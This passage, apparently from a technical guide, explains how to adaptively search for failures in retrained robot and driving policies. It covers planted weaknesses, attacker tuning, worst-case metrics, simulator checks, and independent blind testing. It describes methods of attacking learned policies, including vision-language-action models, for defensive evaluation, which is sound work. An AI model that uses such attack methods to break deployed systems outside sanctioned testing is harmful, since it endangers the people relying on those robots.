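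Their solution was to give each region a threshold that rises slowly. A scene's score is its failure rate minus the threshold t, and after each scene with failure rate P the threshold becomes

0.9 t + 0.1 max(P, t).

If the threshold starts at zero, a first scene that fails 75% of the time scores 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075. A second scene in the same region with the same failure rate scores 0.675, and a third scores about 0.61. Failures in that region still add to the score, but gradually less, which encourages the search to try other regions.

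This spreads the search out, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from an easy success. That problem is worse for a retrained policy, which may succeed in almost every scene the search tries at first. A finer score can use measurements from within the rollout, such as how close the gripper came to missing the rim, how many attempts the grasp took, or how near the arm came to a collision. A more general score could come from *ActProbe* (2026), which trains a small network to estimate, at each step, the probability that the rollout will fail, based on the actions the policy outputs. The estimate is meant to raise an alarm before a failure becomes visible, but a search could also use it to rank successful rollouts.

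Any substitute score can mislead. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defence evaluations had maximised a score that was a poor proxy for attack success, so an attack could fail even with a perfect optimiser. For example, a search that maximises rollout time may find scenes where the robot is slow but reliable. A failure predictor trained on the base policy may also give low scores to the retrained policy's new kinds of failure; outdated detectors made similar errors in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The tester can check a score by running a few dozen scenes from across its range, at least 20 times each, to see whether the robot fails more often in scenes with worse scores. The tester still reports confirmed failures rather than substitute scores.

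### Searching again after a change

Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if it takes account of any changes made to the defence after an evaluation. They compare the last adaptive attack to a model's final run on its test data. For a robot, the changes that matter include further training, a new camera calibration, a filter that blocks risky movements, and a different number of actions executed between observations. Each can unintentionally move the weak spots, so the tester should revisit the hypotheses about where the policy fails as well as replay the old failures. For example, if a filter stops the arm near the edge of the table, the tester could search for tasks that require the arm to go there.

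### Telling a robust policy from a broken search

An adaptive search that finds nothing may have got stuck, as some of the Go attackers did. Several checks can reveal this, and most take little time or compute in simulation.

| Check | What a working search should do | What a failed check suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the same search on the base policy | Rediscover confirmed failures | A fault in the code, or a search too weak for this perturbation space |
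| Run it on a policy with a planted weakness | Find the weakness far more often than random sampling does | The search can't reach weaknesses of that size or kind |
| Double the search budget | Find nothing clearly worse | The search had not finished, so the result reflects the budget |
| Widen the limits in steps | Find more failures, until the policy fails every time | The simulator isn't applying the changes, or the scoring is wrong |
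| Spend the same budget on random conditions | Do at least as well as the random sample | The search is stuck, or its score leads it away from failures |

If some of an adaptive search's runs start at the base policy's known failures, they will find those failures immediately, so the search can pass the base-policy check even if it can't reach failures from farther away. For this check, the tester should use only the distant starting points.

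#### Planting a weakness

The base policy's failures may be large and obvious, while the ones left after retraining are small. By planting a weakness, the tester can choose its size. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for image classifiers. They replaced only the last layer of the defended network and trained the new layer to give one label to an image and its very slightly altered copies, and another label to copies altered by the maximum amount allowed. Every copy in the second group was then an adversarial example that a competent attack should have been able to find. They ran the original attacks from thirteen published evaluations on these modified networks, and eleven fell short of the 95% pass mark.

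One of the attacks found an adversarial example only 4% of the time because a bug let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from about 60% to 1% or less.

A tester can plant a failure in a robot policy by adding a thin layer of code that makes the gripper close too early in one small region of the perturbation space and passes the policy's actions through unchanged everywhere else. For example, the region could be scenes with the bowl near a chosen spot and the light low on the left. Someone other than the searcher should choose the region. If the search relies on the policy's activations, this test is unfair because the code changes the actions but not the activations. The tester can instead fine-tune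 a copy of the policy on bad demonstrations from that region, then confirm that the copy fails there.

The size of the planted region sets the difficulty of the test. A region that spans a tenth of the allowed range in each of two dimensions fills 1% of the space, and 800 random scenes will almost certainly hit it, so finding it shows little about the search. If the region spans a tenth of the range in each of four dimensions, 800 random scenes hit it only about 8% of the time, so a search that finds it in nine out of ten placements has real ability. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random sampling at that setting. Sharp edges can make the test too hard because they give an optimiser no slope to follow. Real weaknesses often have a slope, so the planted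 failure should become more likely toward the centre of the region.

Passing Zimmermann and colleagues' test doesn't prove that the search is good enough, because two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the test was so easy that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked but its users had aimed it at the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. Someone testing a robot policy could make the same kind of mistake by giving a sound search the wrong success criterion, which is a good reason to watch some of the rollouts scored as successes.

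Failing the test is also inconclusive, because some attacks fell short of the pass mark and still broke the defences they targeted. The tester can use these checks to judge how much to trust a search that found no failures, but a confirmed failure counts however poor the search was.

#### Budget and limits

Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting an attack's success against the number of steps, then doubling the steps to check that the curve has levelled off. The curve also levels off when a search is stuck, so they advise restarting from different random points and report that at least ten restarts have proved effective. Most teams can't run ten full searches on hardware, but they can usually run them in a simulator.

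With no limits, any attack should succeed every time, and Carlini and colleagues treat anything less as a sign that the attack is being applied incorrectly. For the bowl task, the tester could raise the maximum camera tilt in steps until the bowl leaves the picture. If the policy still succeeds, the simulator may be cutting the tilt back to its old maximum. In the same test with object positions, the step that repairs mismatched scenes may be moving the bowl back. If failures become rarer as the limits widen, the search more likely has too few rollouts to cover the larger space. Failures beyond the written limits are for diagnosis only and don't count against the policy.

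*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) automates some of this diagnosis with six indicators that detect when a gradient-based attack has gone wrong. Robot searches seldom have gradients, but their logs contain similar warnings. Long runs of tied scores, scenes clustered at one limit, or a repair step that alters nearly every proposal suggest that the search isn't really exploring.

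### Nature is not an adversary

One objection to adaptive search is that kitchen conditions, such as sunlight through a window, don't adapt to a policy's training the way spammers adapt to a filter. On this view, the search holds kitchen robots to too strict a standard, and retraining to meet it may worsen everyday performance in ways users would notice.

One reason to adapt the search is that retraining fitted the policy to the failures an earlier search found, which makes that search an unusually easy test. The tester adapts the new search to remove this advantage. The tester doesn't need to assume an adversary to justify this, because the policy has changed even if the robot's environment hasn't. How much weight a found failure deserves is a separate question that depends on what the developer claims.

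A security claim is about people who deliberately choose the conditions, such as a passer-by who shoves a delivery robot or a user who words an instruction to cause trouble. Testing it requires at least an adaptive search over everything such a person could do, regardless of how often the conditions arise by accident. The claim also requires a plausible attacker. Carlini and colleagues remark that people may have little financial motive to attack self-driving cars, although papers often assume they will.

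A safety claim has to cover rare conditions even when there is no attacker, because a fleet of robots makes enough attempts to meet them by chance. If 500 robots each make 400 attempts a day, a condition that arises once in a million attempts will occur about 73 times a year, but a random test of 10,000 rollouts has only a 1% chance of including it. Adaptive search is most valuable for these conditions, because if a capable search can't make the policy fail, chance is unlikely to. However, a failure that the search does find may depend on a coincidence that no fleet will ever meet.

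The search can account for how likely a failure is. Corso and Kochenderfer reward their searcher for causing a failure and add a small multiple of log p, where p is the natural probability of each disturbance. In their driving example, the pedestrian keeps a steady speed at 96% of time steps and accelerates in any given direction at 1%. Each extra swerve makes a scenario 96 times less likely, so the reward favors the collision that needs the fewest swerves. For a household robot, the developer would have to estimate these probabilities from records of real homes, and a poor estimate could steer the search away from conditions that matter. Searching once with the likelihood term and once without it is safer.

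The objection is right about claims of average reliability, such as a 98% success rate in a warehouse, because estimating that number requires a random sample of warehouse conditions. A search can still help when failures are too rare for a random sample to catch. Uesato and colleagues also used their fall predictor for this, in a form of importance sampling. They drew starting poses at the natural rate, ran each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and weighted each fall by the inverse of that probability. A pose with a predicted risk of 1% had a one in ten chance of being run, so a fall from it counted ten times as much as a fall from a pose predicted to fail for certain. After rescaling for the skipped poses, the estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as the predicted risk is never zero where a fall is possible. A poor predictor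 only increases the number of rollouts the estimate needs to settle.

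## Choosing different algorithms, seeds, settings and simulators

A search designed around the retraining can still miss failures because of how its algorithm chooses the next conditions to try. Running several searches helps only as far as they differ. Two searches with different names will probably miss many of the same failures if they share a starting point, scoring rule and simulator.

### What each kind of algorithm tends to miss

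Random sampling takes no account of earlier results. That makes it slow, but a misleading score can't steer it away from failures. If a weakness fills a share v of the perturbation space, the chance that at least one of n evenly spread random scenes falls inside it is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

A random sample of 800 scenes has only a 55% chance of including a weakness that fills a thousandth of the space, so random sampling tends to miss small weaknesses. A tester who samples only near the default layout will also miss distant ones. When Zhao and colleagues sampled only near the default layout, they found few failures in OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the two stronger VLAs.

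CMA-ES moves quickly toward the centre of a weakness when failures become gradually more frequent in that direction, because it stretches its search distribution along directions that recently led to more failures. But one distribution can follow only one slope at a time, so a run tends to miss separate weaknesses elsewhere and narrow ones with no slope leading to them.

Quality-diversity searches such as Q-DEG reward failures that differ from those already found. On the weaker VLAs, CMA-ES found about as many usable failures as Q-DEG, but on π0.5, the hardest to break, Q-DEG found more. Zhao and colleagues think its varied scenes helped it find unusual ones. A retrained policy should be harder to break than its base policy, so the π0.5 result is a reason to include a quality-diversity search, though one model is weak evidence.

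Searching for diverse failures leaves less of the budget for exploring each kind in depth. Q-DEG's map has 10,000 squares, and a budget of 800 scenes can fill at most 8% of them. The map also separates scenes by only two numbers, which capture about half of the variation in the policy's initial activations. Two scenes that produce similar initial activations but later fail for different reasons can land in the same square, and the search then gains little from finding the second.

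Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict a failure rate, with an uncertainty, for each untried scene. The algorithm then tries scenes where the predicted rate is high or very uncertain. This suits settings where only a few rollouts are practical, such as tests on hardware. The usual model assumes that nearby scenes have similar failure rates, so after the policy succeeds in one scene, the search may skip the scenes around it and miss a small region of failures with sharp edges. The method also works less well with many dimensions, because with 25, few scenes are close enough for the result in one to help predict the result in another.

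An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can find failures that depend on timing, such as those caused by a push just as a foot lands. But it needs many rollouts, and a training run may settle on a single strategy or get stuck, as in the walking and Go experiments.

### What two searches still share

| Change | What varies | What usually stays the same | What the tester can rule out if results agree |
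| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New seed | The random draws, and so the search's path | Algorithm, settings, score, limits, simulator | One lucky or unlucky run |
| New settings | How widely and how fast the search explores | Basic strategy, score, limits, simulator | Some cases of poor tuning |
| New algorithm | How earlier results guide the next choice | Score, limits, success criterion, simulator | A quirk of one way of searching |
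| New simulator | Physics and image rendering | Object models, success criterion, often the tester | An error in one simulator |

A new algorithm can leave much of the search unchanged. The three main searches that Zhao and colleagues compared used the same 25 dimensions, simulator and repair step, and all began with small variations on the default layout. All three also discarded scenes that the policy failed every time, so even perfect agreement between them would provide no information about those scenes.

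Different algorithms can also share a fault because they share code. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports a bug in a routine that looks for harmful sensor errors during training. The bug shrank the random noise that the routine needed to leave its starting point. Later methods built on that code inherited the bug, so comparing them with one another would not have exposed it.

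### New perturbations from the same algorithm

In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) retrained simulated walking robots to cope with faulty motors. The researchers simulated the faults by multiplying each joint's torque command by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, or between 0.5 and 1.5 for the four-legged Ant. The factors stayed fixed throughout a rollout. They searched for harmful factors using differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones by adding the difference between two members to a third.

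The evaluation used new factors from another run of differential evolution. This is a better test than reusing the training factors because the policy had not trained on the new ones. But the algorithm and limits were the same, and according to an appendix, the test factors came from attacking the base policy. The evaluation is therefore a held-out test with separate search runs for training and testing, rather than a fresh search against the retrained policy.

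The appendix includes a second attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which also targeted the base policy. At every step, PGD picks new torque factors by following the gradient of a network that estimates future reward. The table gives average scores after 3 million steps of retraining, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Robot | Attack used in the test | Base policy | Retrained on differential evolution | Retrained on PGD |
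| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Differential evolution | 13.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | PGD | 11.8 | 73.0 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Differential evolution | 12.1 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| HalfCheetah | PGD | 35.2 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Ant | Differential evolution | −21.0 | 118.5 | 103.1 |
| Ant | PGD | 72.1 | 49.6 | 97.1 |

Retraining the Ant policy on perturbations found by differential evolution raised its score from −21.0 to 118.5 on new perturbations found the same way. Under PGD, the retrained policy scored 49.6, below the base policy's 72.1. It had also scored below the base policy after 1 million and 2 million steps, so an unlucky final checkpoint probably doesn't explain the lower score.

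PGD was by far the weaker attack on the base version of Ant, so a tester who picked the attack that hurt the base policy most would have used differential evolution and missed the damage. Hopper and HalfCheetah did improve under PGD after training on differential evolution, but less than they did under differential evolution itself. Since neither attack targeted the retrained policies, a new search against them might lower their scores further.

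### One driver, several scenario generators

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares attacks on simulated cars. Each attack is a scenario generator that starts from recorded traffic and changes how other road users move. One trained driving policy collided in 16.8% of unmodified recordings. Across eight generators, its collision rate ranged from 69.6% with Heuristic to 13.9% with GOOSE, which was lower than in the unmodified recordings. A developer who picked the generator after seeing these results could describe the policy as fairly safe or very dangerous.

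The paper also introduces its own generator, ADV-0, which keeps updating its attacks as the driving policy improves. The next table gives crash rates in per cent for policies trained in four ways. Each figure is an average over six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five seeds each.

| Test scenarios | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with Heuristic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
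| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| Heuristic | 31.0 | 27.9 | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| SAGE | 33.9 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 26.3 |
| CAT | 36.8 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| ADV-0 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 28.9 |

The SAGE row is the most useful for judging whether gains carry over, because none of these policies trained with SAGE. In that row, ADV-0 training lowered the crash rate by 7.6 points compared with training on recorded traffic. It also lowered the rate in every other row. This pattern is much more convincing than a gain under one generator, such as when π0.5 improved greatly on Q-DEG scenes but only slightly on CMA-ES scenes. The policies still crashed in more than a quarter of SAGE scenarios.

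The Heuristic generator was the strongest against the single driving policy but the weakest of the four in this table. The policies, and possibly the generator's settings, differed between the two comparisons. A ranking of attacks from one experiment is a poor guide to choosing an attack for the next.

The scoring rule also limits what a generator can find. CAT searches for collisions, whereas ADV-0 searches for scenarios that lower the car's total reward, so it also finds ones where the car stalls at a junction or leaves its route. All the generators ran in one simulator, MetaDrive, on scenes from one collection of recorded traffic, so none of them could reveal a failure that MetaDrive can't reproduce.

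### Tuning one attacker in 432 ways

Andam and colleagues studied how much an attacker's own training settings matter. They trained policies for three simulated walking robots, using six methods intended to protect against small sensor errors. They then used three kinds of attacker:

- Robust SARSA trains a network to estimate how good each action is, then looks for sensor errors that lead to bad actions.
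- SA-RL trains a policy that outputs the false sensor readings directly.
- PA-AD trains a policy that picks a harmful action, then computes the false readings most likely to make the robot take it.

For PA-AD, the researchers varied two learning rates and three other training settings, which gave 432 combinations. They ran all of them against each of the six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each defence, or about 22 combinations. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of combinations on both by the number on either. For example, two lists of 22 with five combinations in common would have an overlap of 5/39, or 13%. The overlap was low, so the best settings against one defence were mostly not among the best against another.

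This is a reason not to reuse attacker settings tuned on the base policy. The evidence is indirect, because the six defences were different training methods rather than successive versions of one policy, and a retrained policy may resemble its base policy more closely than those defences resembled each other. But a tester can only find out whether the old settings are still good enough by retuning them on the retrained policy.

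In the full test, each policy faced 2,328 attackers: 1,296 PA-AD (432 combinations with three seeds each), 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA. Earlier papers typically used between 30 and about 200. Of the six policies for the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one trained with WocaR-RL earned the highest reward without an attack (5,666) but the lowest when each faced its strongest attacker (−89).

The type of attacker mattered too. A policy trained with PA-ATLA for the Walker2d robot scored 5,781 without an attack and 4,701 under the strongest SA-RL attacker, but only 1,624 under Robust SARSA. SA-RL was the strongest attacker against Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, on the same robot, so testing both policies with a single type of attacker would have overestimated the robustness of at least one.

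These minimums may still be too high, because Andam and colleagues also used the full set of attackers to choose each defence's training settings. The policies they report are therefore partly those that happened to do well against that set. Attackers trained after that choice would give a fairer result.

### Why the average over attackers misleads

An attacker that fails provides little information about a policy, but an average over attackers weights failed and successful ones equally. In a comparison of five policies under 432 attackers, one policy had a higher mean and median reward than another, even though it earned almost nothing under some attackers and the other never did. Andam and colleagues therefore prefer the minimum, which is the reward under the strongest attacker, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean reward over the worst share α of attackers.

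An invented example with 100 attackers shows how the measures differ. Policy A earns 5,000 under 97 attackers and nothing under the other three. Policy B earns 4,000 under all of them.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 4,850 | 4,000 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 4,250 | 4,000 |

The ranking changes with α, so the tester should fix α before seeing the results. The ranking also changed in the real data on Walker2d, where Advis beat a method called SA-Reg over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer but did worse over larger shares. A small α is appropriate if a single effective attack would be unacceptable.

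CVaR also depends on which attackers are in the list. If a tester adds a hundred weak ones, the worst 5% includes milder attacks, and the policy looks better even though it hasn't changed. The minimum avoids this problem because adding an attacker can't raise it. But the minimum is more sensitive to chance, so the strongest attackers need confirmation rollouts.

Andam and colleagues scored each attacker by the interquartile mean of 1,000 rollouts, which is the average of the middle half. This reduces noise but drops the worst quarter of rollouts, so an attack that made a robot fall in one rollout out of five could leave the score almost unchanged. The plain failure rate is a better measure when testing for falls or collisions.

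Evaluating the six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, not counting tuning the defences. That is about 36 minutes of CPU time per attacker, and a 64-core machine could finish one robot in five to six days. The policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so running the same number of attackers against a VLA would take far more compute.

### Combining searches case by case

Even the strongest attacker can miss failures that other attackers find. Suppose two attackers each try to make a policy fail in the same 100 starting scenes by changing the conditions within fixed limits. Each succeeds in 30 scenes, with 10 in common, so together they make the policy fail in 50.

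| | Search B breaks the scene | Search B doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Search A breaks the scene** | 10 | 20 |
| **Search A doesn't** | 20 | 50 |

A scene counts as broken if either search finds a confirmed failure there, so the policy fails in 50 scenes. Averaging the two searches' counts, or using only the stronger search, gives 30, which understates the total by 20.

The size of the overlap also helps the tester judge whether a third search would break more scenes. If the two searches broke scenes independently of each other, they would share about nine. They share 10, so they seem to find largely unrelated failures, and a third search could well break some of the remaining 50 scenes. If they had shared 28, the tester would have less reason to expect that, unless both searches missed the same kinds of failure.

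Counting case by case requires a fixed list of cases, but some searches, including Q-DEG, create whole scenes instead of altering given ones. For those searches, the tester can either choose the starting layouts in advance and run a separate, smaller search around each, or group the failures found into clusters and count each cluster once. Clusters work for describing one policy, but fixed layouts make it easier to compare two, because both are then tested on the same 100 cases.

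Running more searches also makes it more likely that a chance failure will be mistaken for a weakness, so confirmation rollouts become more important. The base and retrained policies should be compared using the same number of searches with the same budgets, because the policy that is searched more will tend to look worse.

### When every search uses the same simulator

Simulator errors can affect every algorithm at once. Some create false failures, for example if the simulated gripper passes through the bowl's rim at certain angles. A search is good at finding such errors because it favours whatever makes the rollout fail. Other errors hide real failures. If the simulated bowl has too much friction to slip, no search in that simulator will find a grasp that fails by slipping.

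The tester can first replay found failures in the same simulator with a smaller time step and slightly different friction, which takes little work. A failure that disappears after either change may depend on a detail of the calculation. The tester can then replay the remaining failures in a second simulator. If they recur there, an error in the first simulator is less likely to be the explanation, unless both simulators use the same faulty object models or contact settings. If they don't recur, the tester still has to work out which simulator is wrong.

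Hardware tests can settle that question for scenes that can be reproduced, as they did for Goel and colleagues' printed plugs. A person placing the bowl by hand may miss a weakness that is only a few millimetres wide, so it helps to try several positions around the reported one. Zhao and colleagues' hardware trials used two tasks and don't appear to have recreated particular scenes from the search, so they are evidence about how retraining carries over to a real arm, not about whether the simulated failures were real.

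Replaying failures found in one simulator can't uncover failures that don't occur there. To find those, the tester needs to search separately in the second simulator and run the policy on hardware in some randomly chosen scenes where it succeeded in simulation. Failures on hardware would show which parts of the simulator make the task too easy.

### Learned world models as evaluators

A learned world model could replace a physics simulator. It is a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see after a given series of actions. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their model, HF-WM, on six robot policies that had each attempted the same 90 real sessions. HF-WM used the first image of a session and the policy's actions to generate a video of what would follow. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

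The predicted success rates closely matched the real ones, with a correlation of 0.983 across the six policies. Tu and colleagues conclude that HF-WM reflects real performance accurately. That seems fair for ordinary sessions, although six policies are a small sample. The result doesn't show that HF-WM would be accurate on conditions chosen by a search.

An average can be right even when many individual predictions are wrong, because false failures and false successes can cancel out. A search needs correct predictions for individual scenes, and it selects the scenes with the worst predicted outcomes. Suppose a policy fails in one scene in 1,000, and a world model predicts all of those failures but also wrongly predicts failure in 2% of the other scenes. Its estimate of the failure rate is off by only about two percentage points, but a search that reports every predicted failure in 10,000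 scenes will report about 10 real failures and 200 false ones.

HF-WM was also given the actions, so the policy did not have to choose them from generated images. Testing a new lighting condition would require the policy to do so, and an error in one image could change the next action and everything after it. Failures are also difficult to simulate, since robot datasets consist mostly of successes. Tu and colleagues found that earlier world models were consistently less accurate on failed attempts. They trained HF-WM on altered actions, such as closing the gripper at the wrong time, and it did better. But most perturbations in a failure search change the scene, not the robot's actions.

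World models are still useful for screening. A search can use one to rank thousands of scenes with little compute, and the tester can then run the worst scenes in a physics simulator or on hardware. The tester should also run a random sample of the scenes where the model predicted no failure, to estimate how many real failures it missed.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If one run of an algorithm has probability q of finding a particular weakness, the probability that at least one of two independent runs finds it is 2q − q². If q is 20%, two runs have a 36% chance, so doubling the length of a single run is better only if it raises the chance above 36%. Testers can estimate both chances by planting several weaknesses and trying short and long runs on them.

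Switching algorithms for the second run is often better than changing only the seed. Suppose half of a policy's weaknesses can be found only by algorithm A and the other half only by algorithm B, and each run has a 40% chance of finding each weakness its algorithm can find. Two runs of A find 32% of the weaknesses on average, while one run of each finds 40%. But if B is worse than A at everything, the second run should also use A.

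Splitting the budget across too many runs leaves each one too short to be useful. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 3,200 rollouts gave CMA-ES 100 batches of eight scenes. Ten runs on the same budget would get 10 batches each, which is very few for learning a direction in 25 dimensions. The Go experiments are also evidence for long runs, since the strongest attacker emerged only after much more training than the attackers that got stuck had received.

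None of these studies tested a rule for dividing the budget. With 40,000 rollouts for the retrained policy, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Reserve 4,800 for confirmation, enough for 20 rollouts at each of 240 reported failures.
2. Spend 25,600 on four algorithms with two seeds each, at 3,200 rollouts per run. One of the four should be random sampling.
3. Spend the remaining 9,600 in three blocks of 3,200. If a run was still finding new clusters of failures in its last quarter, extend it. If none was, start a new run of the algorithm that found the most clusters missed by the others, with new settings.
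4. Give the base policy the same budget and apply the same rule to it. The extra blocks may go to different algorithms, which is acceptable as long as the tester wrote the rule down beforehand.

When an attacker has many training settings, searching the full grid may take too much compute. Andam and colleagues tried random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings for Robust SARSA, which has 144 settings in its full grid. None produced a stronger attack than the best one from the grid, but the larger samples came close, so a few dozen random settings are a sensible fallback. However, this comparison covered only one type of attacker against policies trained with one method.

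A tester can do more runs with the same number of rollouts by scoring candidate scenarios without simulating each one. ADV-0 estimates how harmful a candidate is by overlaying it on the car's recent paths. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a check of this method against 12,800 full simulations. The car's average reward was 29.9 under attacks chosen by the estimate and 27.6 under attacks chosen by simulating every candidate, so the estimate produced somewhat weaker attacks.

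## Using a separate team and keeping the test unused over several rounds

Every test search requires decisions about which algorithms to run, when to stop and which failures to dismiss as simulator errors. The people who retrained the policy are poorly placed to make those decisions, even if they are honest.

Developers tend to test what they already thought of. A developer who believes that lighting causes most failures will search lighting, retrain on it and then test it again. Zhao and colleagues, for example, had a training rule that dropped scenes the policy always failed, and they applied the same rule in testing. A tester who had not designed the retraining might have asked what happened to those scenes.

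Developers also have an interest in stopping early. Suppose one weakness remains and each search run has a 40% chance of finding it. Three planned runs will all miss it 22% of the time, but a developer who stops after the first clean run will miss it 60% of the time. A reported failure also often prompts the developer to look for a bug in the simulator, while a clean result doesn't prompt them to look for a bug in the search.

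### Who should know what

The testers can be told everything about the policy, which an adaptive search requires. The developers should see no test failures until they have frozen the policy, meaning its weights and any other software that affects its actions. Recording a digital fingerprint of the frozen files lets anyone check later that the tested policy is the one on the robot.

| Information | Searchers | Hardware operators and scorers | Developers before the freeze |
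| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, training data and old failures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perturbation limits and success criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithms, seeds and starting points of the test search | Yes | No | No |
| Failures from the test search | Yes | Only as scenes to set up | No |
| Which policy is running in a trial | Yes | No | No |

Developers can know the limits of a test without knowing its contents. MITRE, a US non-profit, tests security companies' products by imitating real cyberattacks. It chooses the attack techniques from a scope document, and the companies don't know which ones it will choose, as a MITRE engineer explains in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*.

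### When testers should be blind

In blind testing, the person running a trial doesn't know which policy is controlling the robot. This helps against a separate bias, since an operator who hopes the retraining worked may place the bowl slightly more favourably for the retrained policy or give it the benefit of the doubt on a clumsy grasp.

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised blind comparisons of seven robot policies at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator asked a central server for two policies and received only their network addresses. The evaluator then arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both policies back to back from closely matched starting conditions. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and recorded which one was better and why. Blinding was a sensible precaution because Pertsch was also first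 author of the paper on the strongest policy tested.

Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more confidently. Expectations can easily influence impressions like that.

RoboArena's 612 comparisons gave a ranking closer to a reference ranking than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did. However, the evaluators had produced the reference by running the other five policies on the same 612 tasks. The reference therefore shared tasks and some rollouts with RoboArena's ranking, which gave RoboArena an advantage.

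RoboArena measures typical performance on tasks that evaluators choose, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that its design makes it hard to vary only one condition. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later evaluation project, repeats that criticism. RoboArena's paired trials are the part worth copying for a retrained policy. The searchers give operators a shuffled list of scenes that includes failures of both the base policy and the retrained one. The operators run both policies in each scene, in random order, without knowing which policy is which or where the scene came from. Blinding adds little if a simulator scores the trials automatically, unless a person decides whether a scene is impossible.

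RoboArena needs two changes for this purpose. Its policies run on their submitters' servers, which protects proprietary weights, but those servers receive the camera images and instructions from every trial. A developer could therefore learn the test scenes or alter the policy between trials, so the testers or a third party should host the policy instead. RoboArena's safety check on new policies also covers only a few scenes, with a trained evaluator ready to intervene. A blind operator working through found failures has no warning of what the robot may do, so someone who knows the failures should stand by the stop button.

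### How GARD divided the work

GARD was a four-year programme on protecting machine learning systems from attack, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), planned for several teams to develop defences and one to build an evaluation testbed. An organisation could apply for both, but DARPA would not give any part of the evaluation contract to one it had chosen to develop defences. A separate Government Evaluator would design the scenarios and conduct the evaluations.

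The call also gives a good reason not to let defenders choose the attack. One of its measures is how much accuracy a system loses under attack despite its defence, and DARPA warns that this measure can be gamed by using a weak attack.

GARD was less strict about secrecy. Defence teams were to get ample notice of the scenarios, and the programme relied only on published attacks, which the evaluation team could adapt to a scenario but not replace with new ones. These rules make it easier to compare many defences on equal terms, but they also let defenders prepare for every attack in the literature. A robot tester can copy GARD's division of roles and still invent new attacks.

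Independent testers also need practice. DARPA (2021) describes "test dummies" from Google Research, defences with known flaws that evaluators can learn to break. A new robot-testing team could train the same way on old policies whose weaknesses the developers have confirmed.

### What a separate team doesn't fix

A separate team can still depend on the developers' tools. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, says in the Open Source Initiative podcast episode *How to secure AI systems* that the programme offered one toolkit, ART, to developers and another, Armory, to test teams. But Armory takes much of its attack code from ART, so a bug in that code could make a defence look strong to both groups. Draper also names IBM as a key developer of ART and as one of the companies doing most of the testing.

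The same applies to a shared simulator, whose errors hide the same failures from both teams, however little they talk to each other.

Making the testers financially independent is harder. In GARD, one agency paid both the defence teams and the teams testing them, and it had less stake in any single defence than that defence's inventors had. A testing firm hired directly by a robot company has a reason to please that company, because it will want to be hired again. Before anyone sees a result, the contract can fix the fee, the search budget, the stopping rule and the right to publish. That removes the easiest ways for the company to apply pressure, but the firm still has an incentive to please it.

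Independence doesn't make a search strong either, as the separately trained validation attackers in Go showed.

### Keeping a search unused over three rounds

Developers rarely retrain only once. If they train on the failures a test search finds, that search becomes a training search, and a good score on it later shows only that the policy does well against a search it was trained on.

A practical scheme separates three searches:

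- Developers run development searches as often as they like and train on everything they find.
- Testers run a validation search on a few candidate policies and disclose as little as possible, usually just which candidate is best.
- Testers run a final search once, on the frozen policy, and report the result whatever it is.

Here is how three rounds might go on the bowl task.

| Round | What the developers do | What the testers disclose | Status of the validation search |
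| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Retrain three candidates on failures from their own searches | Candidate 2 is the best | Still usable |
| 2 | Search candidate 2, retrain it and submit the result as policy 4 | Policy 4 is not clearly better than candidate 2; then, on request, 30 failures | Now a training search, so the testers design a new one |
| 3 | Retrain on the 30 failures and submit policy 5 | Policy 5 is clearly better than candidate 2 | The new search is still usable |

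In round 2, the developers couldn't explain from their own searches why policy 4 was no better, so it was reasonable for them to ask for the failures. But once they had seen those failures, the search that found them could no longer be used for validation. The replacement search should use a different algorithm or distant starting points, and the testers must run it on candidate 2 as well as policy 5, because scores from two searches aren't comparable.

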